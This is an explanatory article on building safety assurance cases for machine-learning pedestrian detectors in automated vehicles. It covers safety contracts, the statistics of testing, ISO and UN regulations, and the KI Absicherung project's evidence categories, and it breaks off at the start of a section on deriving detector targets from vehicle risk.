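# Combining safety evidence for machine-learning perception in vehicles

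## What an assurance case for machine-learning perception must show

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore rigs have written safety cases for decades. Car makers now have to write them for neural networks trained to find pedestrians, signs and obstacles in camera images, and the older methods fit these networks badly. Evidence here means any work product of development, testing or operation that supports or undermines a claim, such as a table of detection rates or the instructions for the people who labelled the training images.

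Safety in the automotive sense is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is a weaker standard than the everyday meaning. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition and adds that incidents are inevitable once automated vehicles drive in real traffic. An assurance case therefore needs an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk or failure that someone declares tolerable, and reasons to believe that the vehicle stays below it.

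### How a detector fails without being broken

A forward camera delivers perhaps 30 images a second. For each image the detector, a network with millions of numerical parameters, computes a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist") and a score between 0 and 1. Further software discards the boxes with low scores, merges boxes that cover the same object and links the rest from frame to frame into tracks, often after comparing them with radar or lidar data. The planner brakes or steers in response to the tracks. Engineers often call the score "confidence", but in assurance work "confidence" means how strongly the argument and evidence justify belief in a claim.

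Developers collect images, pay people to draw boxes around every pedestrian, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes resemble the drawn ones. They then test the network on labelled images kept out of training. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A pedestrian commonly counts as found when this ratio is at least 0.5. The detector's false negative rate is the share of real objects it misses, and its recall is one minus this rate. Lowering the score threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms and more braking for shadows.

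This procedure lacks the kind of specification that a brake controller has. No one has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they manage to specify. This gap is large for camera perception, and developers use labelled examples in place of a written specification.

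Now suppose that a man crosses the road carrying a mattress that hides him from the knees up, and the detector misses him. No chip has failed, the code has no bug, and the network computes exactly as it did in every test. The detector has an insufficiency, which is a limit in a function's specification or performance that can cause harm without any component being broken. A self-diagnosis routine that looks for broken components will not find it. The training set may have held hardly any people behind large objects, or the labelling instructions may have told annotators to skip anyone less than a third visible, in which case the fault lies in the specification. The mattress is the triggering condition, the circumstance on the road that exposes the insufficiency.

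Whether the miss hurts anyone depends on the rest of the vehicle. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, and with half a second of delay and firm braking (8 m/s²) it stops in about 19 metres. If the detector could have seen the man at 40 metres, it can lose him for about a second and a half, or 45 frames, before braking comes too late. Because a run of 45 missed frames can kill someone while a single missed frame does no harm, the false negative rate per frame is only loosely related to the risk of a collision.

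Developers can also narrow the task by restricting the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which they intend the function to work. Excluding heavy snow removes it as a triggering condition, provided that the vehicle recognises snow and responds to it, which also needs evidence. Developers cannot exclude mattresses in the same way from a domain that includes city streets.

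### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation is a diagram language for assurance cases. Rectangles hold goals, which are claims, parallelograms hold the strategies that break a goal into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence. Context and assumptions are attached to the side of the goal they qualify.

For the detector above, the top goal might read: within the operational design domain, missed pedestrians cause no unreasonable risk of collision. A context box fixes the domain as city streets, up to 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lamps, without snow. An assumption states that the camera is clean and correctly aligned, which some other function has to ensure. The strategy is to argue over the ways in which a harmful miss could arise, and it leads to these sub-goals:

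- In at most one encounter in 100,000 does the detector lose a pedestrian within 40 metres for longer than a second and a half. The evidence is a set of recorded and labelled encounters.
- The developers have found the triggering conditions that matter, and the detector copes with each. The evidence is the list from a hazard analysis plus a staged test for every entry, including people who carry things.
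- When the scene leaves the domain, an out-of-distribution monitor (a runtime check that flags inputs unlike the training data) makes the car slow down. The evidence is the monitor's hit rate on recordings from outside the domain.

Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge a specific step. *Addressing uncertainty* adopts a scheme from Hawkins and colleagues (2011) that attaches doubts to three kinds of assertion: those about context (do these streets match the description?), evidence (did the annotators find everyone?) and inference (do the sub-goals together establish the top goal?). In the example, the inference is the weakest part. If the detector misses a pedestrian for a reason nobody has listed, in a scene the monitor does not flag as unusual, only the first sub-goal covers the miss, and that sub-goal is supported entirely by counting.

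The main objection to treating a folder of test reports as a safety case is that it doesn't show how the evidence supports the safety claims. Loba and colleagues describe a "wrapping up" habit, widespread in the car industry in their experience, in which engineers assemble the argument from finished work products shortly before release. An argument written that late tends to be built around whatever evidence already exists. They prefer Tim Kelly's sequence, in which engineers write a preliminary argument after the requirements, an interim one after the first design and validation work, and an operational one before the system enters service. They base this preference on expert experience and earlier literature, not on a comparison of projects that used each approach. Their reasoning is still plausible, because a team that starts from its test results is less likely to notice that it never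 filmed a particular hazard, such as a mattress on the road.

### The safety contract

A safety contract is a statement of what a component guarantees, provided that stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* traces its use for machine-learning driving functions to a 2017 proposal by Burton and colleagues. With M for the trained model, i for an input, A for the assumptions and G for the guarantee, the contract reads:

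for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

For the pedestrian detector, i could be a short clip. A(i) would then require that the scene is in the domain, the lens is clean, and a pedestrian is within 40 metres and at least half visible. G(i, M(i)) would require a matching box within 1.5 seconds. This form is useful because the engineers who design the emergency brake can rely on G without studying the network, and those who look after the camera can see from A what they must deliver.

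The trouble lies in "for every". A colour image of one million pixels can take so many values that their number has about seven million digits, and a single counterexample refutes the contract. Universal claims are within reach only for much simpler functions. In 2021 Burton and colleagues built what *Addressing uncertainty* regards as a convincing case for one, by exploiting properties of the model and its environment that they could determine with high certainty. For a camera detector in a city, developers fall back on a probabilistic form:

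Σ P(i | A) · [G(i, M(i))] ≥ 1 − ε

The sum runs over all inputs that satisfy the assumptions. P(i | A) is the probability of meeting input i on the road, given that the assumptions hold. The square bracket equals 1 where the guarantee holds and 0 where it fails, and ε is the acceptance criterion. The failure rate, weighted by how often each input occurs, must therefore not exceed ε.

Because the failure rate weights encounters by how often they occur, it can stay low even if the detector always fails on a rare group. If one encounter in 2,000 involves a person in a wheelchair and the detector misses every one of them, those misses add only 0.0005 to the failure rate, so the contract can still hold with ε at 0.001. A careful assurance case adds separate contracts for such groups and conditions, or weights each failure by the harm it does.

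The contract's assumptions, A, also need scrutiny. The contract above does not cover a man who is less than half visible behind a mattress, so a detector that never finds such people can still satisfy it. Developers can make almost any contract true by tightening A, but another part of the case must then show that inputs outside A are rare or harmless, or that the vehicle catches them in time.

### Measured and actual failure rates

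Developers don't know P(i | A), so they count k failures in n test samples and report k/n, which they would like to treat as the failure rate on the road. Part of the difference between the two rates is due to chance, which statistics can bound, but the larger part usually has other causes.

If a test set has 98% clear scenes and 2% scenes of rain at dusk, and a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the clear scenes and 20% in the rainy ones, the measured miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. In a city where rain at dusk makes up 10% of encounters, the same detector would miss 2.9%. Developers who know the city's weather can reweight the miss rates, but they have no miss rate for a condition that the test set lacks. Errors in the labels are harder to notice. If the annotators overlooked the same dimly lit pedestrians as the detector, those misses are not counted, and more data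 from the same annotators will not reveal them.

*Addressing uncertainty* uses levels of uncertainty from Dow (2012). At the first two levels, uncertainty is randomness that a variance or a confidence interval can express. At the third, it is unclear whether the evidence is complete enough to support a probability at all, and at the fourth, the structure that generates the outcomes is itself unknown. A confidence interval around k/n belongs to the second level. It measures how far chance could have moved the result if the samples came from the road distribution, but whether they did is a question for the higher levels. The paper concludes that a case has to combine quantitative evidence with qualitative argument, and that developers must keep revising it after the vehicle is on the road.

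### Why testing alone falls short

Even without those difficulties the numbers are forbidding. Assume that the samples do come from the road, that each is independent of the others and that every label is right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

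since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. One hundred clean trials support a claim of "at most 3%" and little else. The first sub-goal in the example, one harmful loss in 100,000 encounters, needs 300,000 encounters without a single such loss. If one occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the requirement grows to some 470,000. Retraining strictly resets the count to zero, because the parameters that passed are no longer the ones in the car. For fatal crashes, counted in road miles, the same rule asks for hundreds of millions of miles.

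Counting video frames as independent samples can make a test appear to reach such numbers when it hasn't. The frames of one encounter show the same person in the same clothes and lighting, and the detector tends to find or miss that person in all of them. A thousand encounters of four seconds each, at 30 frames a second, yield 120,000 frames and a bound of 3/120,000, or 0.000025. If the detector either finds or misses the person in every frame of an encounter, the sample size is the thousand encounters and the bound is 0.003, which is 120 times higher.

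Survey statisticians have a rough correction for the cases in between. With m frames per encounter and a correlation ρ between frames of the same encounter, n frames are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, the 120,000 frames are worth about 2,000 independent ones, which gives a bound of 0.0015. A test without failures gives no estimate of how strongly failures cluster, so developers have to get ρ from another source. A thousand encounters filmed by one car in one town are also not fully independent.

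The same dependence between frames means that miss rates can't simply be multiplied to find the probability of a long run of misses. If a detector misses 1% of frames, and the misses are assumed to be independent, the probability that it loses a pedestrian for 45 frames in a row is 0.01⁴⁵, or 10⁻⁹⁰. This figure is far too low when the cause of a miss persists. The man with the mattress stays behind it for all 45 frames, so a detector that misses him in one is likely to miss him in the rest.

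The assurance case therefore also needs evidence about the data, the design, and what the vehicle does when perception fails. A German research project, KI Absicherung, sorted such evidence for a pedestrian detector into four categories. In 2023, *Addressing uncertainty* reported no industry consensus on which methods suffice, so how much evidence is enough remained an open question.

### What the ISO documents ask for

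ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. It asks developers to rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, derive safety requirements whose strictness depends on that rating, and verify the hardware and software against them. It also requires a safety case, for which MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) points to the industry consortium's 2019 guidelines. The mattress is outside the standard's main concern because nothing malfunctions.

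ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", was written for that situation. It requires developers to look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the risk from those they know, and give grounds for believing that the risk from those they don't know is acceptably small. The last requirement is the hard one because of the arithmetic above. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two standards as insufficient for self-driving vehicles and supplements them with ISO 5083 and UL 4600, which centres on a claim-based safety case.

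The third ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), addresses AI directly. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. Developers use its causal model of how insufficiencies arise to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. The document also covers data, testing, and monitoring during operation, but hazard analysis remains under the older standards.

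The ISO document's introduction states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on process or product that would secure an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document concentrates instead on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, with a chapter on how to structure and evaluate one and an example in an annex. Developers therefore have no prescribed list of tests that would be sufficient. This approach is honest, given the state of the field, but it leaves a lot to the assessor, who has to judge each argument on its merits without a standard set of results to compare it with.

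ISO is preparing a successor to ISO/PAS 8800, which is a publicly available specification, a lighter kind of document than a full International Standard. ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised" in February 2026 and registered two parts of a new series as projects on October 7, 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is meant to define the vocabulary and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is meant to set the general requirements and the safety lifecycle. Later parts may cover particular methods, such as machine learning. In June, ISO (2026) also began a separate technical report that is meant to apply the present specification to automotive use cases.

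### Where the law requires a safety case

Following an ISO document is in principle voluntary, but type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, is not. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which will probably include the EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, which each may or may not turn into domestic law.

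The draft UN Regulation and the draft Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both build on a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, the manufacturer must document claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or designated assessor reviews them. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, monitor the vehicles in service and report significant events.

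As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force, but it will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on July 30, 2026, the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. This procedure takes longer than the roughly one month that UN News expected.

Like ISO/PAS 8800, the rules leave room for judgement. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records that at the forum's March 2026 session Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions under which the manufacturer must still state the metrics and targets by which it judges coverage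 of the operational design domain, and under which assessors consider virtual, track and road tests together. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. The passages it quotes do not establish this, and they keep real-world testing as one of three pillars.

These rules start at SAE Level 3, where the driver may look away under some conditions, so they do not cover driver assistance. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in an ordinary car does not need a safety case under Regulation 185, even if it uses the same kind of detector as an automated driving system. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already makes approval depend on documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

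According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the SELF DRIVE Act as the leading bill on automated driving in Congress. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance. A GlobalAutoRegs summary (2026) lists the safety case as one of the possible chapters and says comments are open until July 2027.

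The forum is due to adopt a guidance document on interpreting the UN rules in March 2027. The agenda for a second phase of drafting includes both the safety case and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network performs the whole task from camera image to driving decision. Japan has raised the difficulty of seeing how such a system reaches its decisions. End-to-end systems also pose a problem for the methods described here, because a perception contract has no M(i) to refer to without a separate detector whose boxes someone can compare with labels.

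## Four kinds of evidence for a pedestrian detector in the KI Absicherung project

KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") studied a separate network that finds pedestrians in single camera images, which is an easier case than an end-to-end system. Volkswagen led the project, which ran from July 2019 to June 2022. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021) lists 24 partners, including carmakers, suppliers and universities, and a budget of €41 million. The partners built several types of pedestrian detector, generated artificial street scenes for data, and worked on about 80 techniques for making a network safer or exposing its weaknesses. These techniques produced many test reports, and the project needed a way to explain what each one contributed to the claim that the detector is safe enough.

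### From a gap in the data to a breach of contract

KI Absicherung's approach starts from a causal model that safety engineers have long used (Avizienis et al., 2004). In this model, a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. The project adapted the model to trained networks.

Suppose that the training images show hardly anyone in the rain at dusk. This gap causes an insufficiency in the network, which relies on features that dim, wet images lack. The insufficiency stays hidden until the car meets a pedestrian on a rainy evening. Under this triggering condition, the network returns no bounding box. If a comparison with radar data doesn't recover the pedestrian either, the system breaches its safety contract.

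Gaps in the data are one possible cause. The streets may also change after training, or the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the task. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out the same chain and counts a network's error as a failure only when the later processing steps don't make up for it.

Developers can intervene at both ends of the chain, by removing causes before the car is on the road and by catching errors while it drives. They can also examine the insufficiencies themselves, or simply count the breaches. KI Absicherung derived four categories of evidence from these options:

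- residual failure rates, which show how often the detector breaches its contract in tests;
- insufficiency tests, which look for a particular weakness such as brittleness, poor generalisation or unreliable scores;
- design-time evidence that measures taken during development, such as better training data, work;
- runtime evidence that measures in the moving car, such as an out-of-distribution monitor, work.

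The project's example of an acceptance criterion for the contract was a "remaining accuracy rate" of 95%, with the errors spread evenly over all scenarios. This rate is the share of inputs on which the network is right and gives a score above some threshold, such as 70%. Sensor fusion and a monitor would then have to make it sufficiently unlikely that they and the network all miss a pedestrian. Nobody can tell whether 95% is strict enough without a figure for how many of the network's misses the fusion recovers. The demand for an even spread is arguably the better half of the criterion, because the detector that misses every wheelchair user would fail it.

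### What each category can support

Residual failure rates are the most direct evidence for the contract, but alone they rarely support a strong claim. A network can respond very differently to two images that look alike, so the project set conditions on using these rates. The test report has to state which inputs an average covers, show that the sample is large and varied enough, and break the failures down by type and cause. It also has to justify the intersection-over-union threshold.

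The report should also weight failures by how much they matter. Feifel's December 2025 dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, sorts pedestrians by visibility and distance for this purpose, with reference to braking distances at different speeds. Missing a person in front of the car then counts for more than missing one on a distant park bench.

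Insufficiency tests can undermine the evidence from a low failure rate. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the test set but a third of them when the images are slightly darker, the 1% holds only for images as bright as those in the test set. When Feifel added scattered black and white pixels to a street scene, a state-of-the-art detector no longer found the pedestrian right in front of the car. A single image can't show how often this happens, but it casts doubt on any failure rate measured only on clean images.

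A pass in such a test is less informative than a fail because it covers only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. It still gives developers a reason to believe that the measured failure rate also holds for images close to the tested ones, which is why the project wanted the two categories together.

Design-time evidence is mostly qualitative. Developers can rarely measure how much a clearer labelling guideline lowers the miss rate, so they document how rigorously they applied it, or how much of the operational design domain the training images cover. Such measures make a known cause of failure less likely, but developers can't say by how much. Burton therefore uses failure rates and insufficiency tests to check whether the measures had any effect.

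Runtime evidence concerns errors that remain in the finished network. A car can detect that it has left its domain by comparing its position with a map, reading its rain sensor, or running an out-of-distribution monitor. The project asked for a test of how well the monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and for proof that the monitor's own training and test data suffice. Another option is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same image with randomly chosen parts switched off. Widely differing outputs indicate that the network is uncertain. The method assumes that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images, and the project insisted that developers test this assumption rigorously.

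Burton measures something closer to safety: the share of potentially hazardous errors that the runtime measures catch, known as diagnostic coverage. The two figures can diverge. A monitor may recognise snow almost perfectly and still catch few misses, if most misses happen in ordinary daylight scenes. (SMIRK, a published assurance case for pedestrian emergency braking, has measured results for a monitor of this kind.)

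Burton also writes down how the evidence is supposed to combine. For each safety-relevant property k of the network, E_k is the test result and VT_k the target it has to reach. OT_k is the share of the corresponding errors that the runtime measures catch, and DC_k the share that they need to catch:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

λ on the right is the failure rate of the whole system, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system fulfils its guarantees. Every item on the left has to pass, so a good result for one property can't offset a bad one for another. The arrow stands for an inductive inference, not a proof. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to choose evidence that makes it as small as possible.

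The condition gives no way to calculate how large the leap is. If the network errs in 1% of encounters and the runtime measures catch 90% of those errors, a failure rate of 0.1% remains, but only for the kinds of error on the list. An error of a kind that nobody listed raises λ and changes nothing on the left. Part of Burton's list for a pedestrian detector looks like this:

| Error | Cause | Measure during development, and its metric | Runtime measure, and its metric |
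|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set; coverage of the domain model | None |
| Wrong class | Scores that don't match the real hit rate | Rescaling of the scores; remaining accuracy and error rates | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Training on manipulated images; robustness to such changes | Certificate that small changes cannot alter the output; size of change covered |
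| False alarm | Roads that differ from the training data | None | Out-of-distribution monitor; diagnostic coverage |

Where the last column is empty, developers have to rely entirely on the work done during development. The table assigns a metric to each measure but doesn't set the targets a developer would need in order to use the condition.

### Brittleness, from concern to evidence

KI Absicherung used brittleness as its worked example. A network is brittle if small changes in the image spoil its output. The detector must therefore keep its required performance under reasonable perturbations. The team decides which perturbations are reasonable from the domain definition, the data and the sensor specifications. For example, the detector has to cope with drops and glare if the car drives through autumn rain, and with added noise at night if the sensor is cheap.

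Testers measure the detector's performance under corruption, using real recordings with rain or blur and clean images with artificial noise, blur, colour shifts or rain added. The project called a network robust if it achieved the required performance under all required conditions. It gave no figure for that performance, but if it required a recall of at least 90% under each condition, a detector that reached 96% on clean images, 93% with noise and 81% in rain would fail because of the rain, even though its average is exactly 90%.

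One countermeasure Hüger describes is AugMix, a training method that blends several randomly altered versions of each image and teaches the network to give similar answers for all of them. Another is the Wiener filter, which runs in the car. It converts each incoming image into its frequency components, multiplies them by precomputed values, and converts the result back before the network processes it. This is meant to remove the traces of deliberate manipulation, which are nearly invisible in the image but stand out among the frequencies. Evidence for the same concern can therefore come from both design time and runtime. Good results in artificial rain and the filter's success against attacks are not evidence for each other.

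After retraining, the project evaluated the AugMix detector on 14 corruptions that it had not seen in training, because a network can learn to handle one kind of artificial blur without becoming robust in general. Hüger reports better robustness and generalisation. If recall in the invented example rises to 92% in rain and stays above 90% elsewhere, the team can add the result to the argument. The goal might be "perturbations expected in the domain do not push recall below 90%". A context box lists the perturbations and their strength, and the retest is the evidence.

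The entry also depends on the assumption that the artificial perturbations resemble the real ones. When software adds rain to an image of a dry street, for example, the asphalt doesn't shine and people don't put up umbrellas. The real recordings are meant to support this assumption, and if there are only a few, the assumption is probably the weakest part of the entry.

### Large pedestrians that the detector found badly

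The project's example of design-time evidence was a visual-analytics tool, which lets people explore test results in tables and plots. It records attributes such as the brightness of each image and the size, position and detection quality of each pedestrian. An analyst can plot one attribute against another, draw a box around suspicious points and look at the images they come from.

One plot showed pedestrian size in pixels against intersection over union. Larger pedestrians tended to score higher, as expected, but some scored low, which the average over all pedestrians would have hidden. The analyst selected these large, low-scoring pedestrians and found that several of the images showed people riding bicycles.

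KI Absicherung rightly treated the discovery as a hypothesis for further investigation. The analyst had picked the images because of their low scores, so the cyclists among them don't prove that the detector does worse on cyclists in general. Testing that requires comparing all cyclists with all walkers of similar size and visibility.

The low scores also have more than one possible explanation. The training data may contain too few cyclists. The labels may cover only the rider while the network marks the bicycle as well, in which case the overlap is poor but the car would still brake. Or nobody may have decided whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, in which case the contract needs correcting, not the network. More pictures of cyclists would help only in the first case.

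This kind of exploration is evidence that the developers looked for systematic weaknesses. How much they can find depends on which attributes they recorded. If the table has no column for large carried objects, the low score for the man with the mattress won't stand out from the many other low scores.

### How evidence workstreams operate

The people who invent techniques for neural networks are rarely the ones who write safety cases. KI Absicherung brought the two groups together in what it called evidence workstreams, each with four roles. The method developer devises and implements a measure against an insufficiency and specifies the data it needs. The data engineer builds and manages the dataset and estimates its coverage. The test engineer designs tests to check whether the measure works, and the safety engineer makes sure the measure and the results are valid and turns them into evidence.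 Hüger's version pairs each method developer with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy", and attaches a metric, a test strategy and a small Goal Structuring Notation diagram to the technique.

The work begins with a catalogue of possible measures, which the method developers and safety engineers rank for each insufficiency. The test engineer then designs the tests. The method developer and the safety engineer agree on safety-related metrics, and the data engineer checks whether the data allow statistically significant results. After these steps, the team implements the most promising measures and compares them. If a measure proves effective, the team adds it to the system and includes its test results in the assurance case.

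If a measure proves ineffective, the team can combine it with others, optimise the combination and test again. It can also take a new measure from the catalogue and return to test design, or revisit the safety requirements and the system architecture. Revisiting these may lead to an additional component, such as a second sensor, or a narrower specification.

This order of work avoids the late "wrapping up" that Loba and colleagues criticise, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the method developers test their own measures and help choose the metrics, so the value of the evidence depends heavily on how independent the safety engineer is.

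Testing many measures also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a useless measure has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. If a team tries 20 such measures and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that tests a long catalogue of measures should therefore confirm the one it selects on data not used in the selection, and the assurance case should mention the measures that failed.

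### Who decides that an insufficiency is small enough

The project's argument rests on the rule that if a measure reduces an insufficiency to an acceptable level, this counts as evidence of safety. The rule gives every test a purpose, but the argument then depends on what level is considered acceptable.

ISO 21448 requires quantitative criteria but leaves the values to the developer. KI Absicherung wanted to derive them from the vehicle's safety goals, and traced the acceptable level of remaining risk back to social acceptance and the law, which it described as an open challenge. In practice, a team of specialists decides. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), which applied a similar method to a driverless regional train, states that experts in safety, AI and the application agree on the thresholds together.

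Schnitzer and colleagues turn every concern into requirements that are either met or not. For example, they propose measuring the effect of bad labels by training one copy of the track detector on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones. The difference in performance has to stay below a limit ε. For robustness, the detector has to reach a separate threshold for each condition in the domain, based on the condition's likelihood and severity. The method is clear and easy to audit, but they give no values for ε or the thresholds. They also warn that fixed limits for a single component can create a false sense of confidence, because their effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear.

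To defend the invented threshold of 90% recall in rain, a developer would have to know how often it rains, how long a typical miss lasts, how many misses the radar recovers and how severe the outcomes of the rest are. A team without this knowledge will be tempted to pick a number that the network can reach. The rule then becomes circular, because the team calls the insufficiency acceptable at whatever level it has achieved. Burton's remedy is to require an argument that the measured property correlates with safety-relevant failures. Fixing the threshold before the first test would also help.

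Reducing one insufficiency may increase another, and Burton describes safety assurance as an optimisation across conflicting properties. The team therefore has to repeat the other tests after each retraining.

### Whether the list is complete

Even if every threshold were right, the argument would cover only the insufficiencies on the list. KI Absicherung worked from lists of "safety concerns", meaning underlying problems of neural networks that may make a system less safe. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues drew up an early list at Bosch in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe and colleagues, 2020) grouped the insufficiencies under four headings: opacity, performance problems, faulty internal logic and instability.

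By 2023 the lists had become more detailed. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) presents twelve concerns, half of them about data, including poor labels, overlap between training and test sets, and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists fourteen. The totals aren't directly comparable because the lists divide the same subject matter differently, but each revision is a reason to doubt that the current version is final. Schnitzer and colleagues treat their own list as open and tell developers to add new concerns as they come up.

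A general list can be complete and still fail to point to the hazard that matters. According to *Notbremsassistenten* (Kellerhoff, October 2026), the German motoring club ADAC found that several emergency-braking assistants react too late to people in reflective clothing at night, possibly because of difficulties in capturing the image and recognising people. "Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations" covers this case in a sense, but it wouldn't lead anyone to test a safety vest. Reflective strips make people easier for human drivers to see, so a team that relied on intuition might well have considered them an easy case.

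Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it is hard to show that a list of conditions is complete, and they add a separate search for unknown conditions that degrade performance. They also state that their method does not estimate the probability of harm. It only strengthens confidence that the developers have dealt with the known problems. The same is true of the KI Absicherung approach unless the evidence from measured failure rates is strong enough to cover the unknown problems too.

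### What remained open, and later work

KI Absicherung concluded that developers can build a convincing assurance case for such a detector if the system design explicitly acknowledges the network's insufficiencies and developers determine the remaining failures with sufficient confidence. It left open how to balance quantitative and qualitative evidence. Suppose that recall in rain is two points below target, but an audit finds the labelling process excellent. The approach provides no way to weigh one against the other. The detector would fail Burton's condition, and an assessor who wanted to accept it would have to rely on judgement. Later work on traffic-sign recognition tries to address this numerically by discounting test scores.

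*Safe AI for autonomous driving*, a statement from the project's scientific coordinator, Fraunhofer IAIS, says that the project created an industry consensus on a method for building an evidence-based safety argument. A year later, *Addressing uncertainty* found that the industry had not agreed on which methods suffice. These findings are compatible because the partners agreed on how to organise the evidence, which is easier than agreeing on how much evidence is enough.

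Feifel's dissertation tries to remove one concern, the opacity of the network, by design. His detector recognises people by head, torso, arm and leg. The network has a reference vector for each body part, a list of numbers that represents the part's typical features. Training moves the features of every image patch that shows an arm closer to the arm vector and those of background patches further away. The network classifies a patch by the distance of its features from the reference vectors, so an engineer can check which body parts led to a detection.

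To turn this into evidence, Feifel measures how well his detector separates the body parts from the background, on a scale from −1 to 1. On one version of this measure, his detector scores 0.91 and a conventional one scores −0.03. He could calculate the same figure for any network, but argues that it means more here because he built the mechanism that produces the separation and the test confirms that it works. That is a fair argument about understanding the detector, but the measure doesn't yet show how many pedestrians the detector misses.

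The results on unfamiliar data are more useful for a safety case. Feifel trained both detectors on artificial scenes and tested them on real streets. For clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground, the interpretable detector scored 60% on segmenting body parts and the conventional one scored 48%. Additional training on unlabelled real images raised the interpretable detector's score to 67%, compared with 75% for a conventional detector trained on labelled real images. The interpretable design therefore seems to reduce a second insufficiency, poor generalisation, although a gap remains. Feifel marks robustness and uncertainty as unresolved in the diagram of his safety argument.

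Safe AI Engineering, a successor to KI Absicherung, began in March 2025 under the leadership of the software company DXC Luxoft and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), according to DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025). It has 24 partners and €34.5 million, and runs until February 2028, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The partners are again working on pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity that cover the detector's whole life, including its monitoring on the road. Fraunhofer IKS is writing the safety requirements as contracts and developing a formal method to quantify how far the detector meets them and how much confidence the safety argument deserves.

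Papers with funding from the project show the direction of this work. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses how to estimate a machine-learning component's performance in its current situation, since a single average would hide differences between situations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) addresses how to express confidence in an argument as a number. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates confidence while the system is running, using a calculus that distinguishes disbelief from lack of knowledge.

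## Two arguments that derive a detector's target from the vehicle's risk

The KI Absicherung project aimed to derive its thresholds from the vehicle's safety goals, but in practice a team of specialists had to choose them. Two papers from 2021 show how parts of that derivation could be done. One starts from the probability of a crash and derives the share of frames in which a detector may miss a car. The other starts from the requirement that the vehicle not drive into a pedestrian and derives where the edges of the predicted box have to be.

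### One missed frame at 80 metres and at 15

With the same delay and braking as in the mattress example, a car at 43 km/h (12 m/s) needs 15 metres to stop. At 30 frames a second, it moves 0.4 metres per frame.

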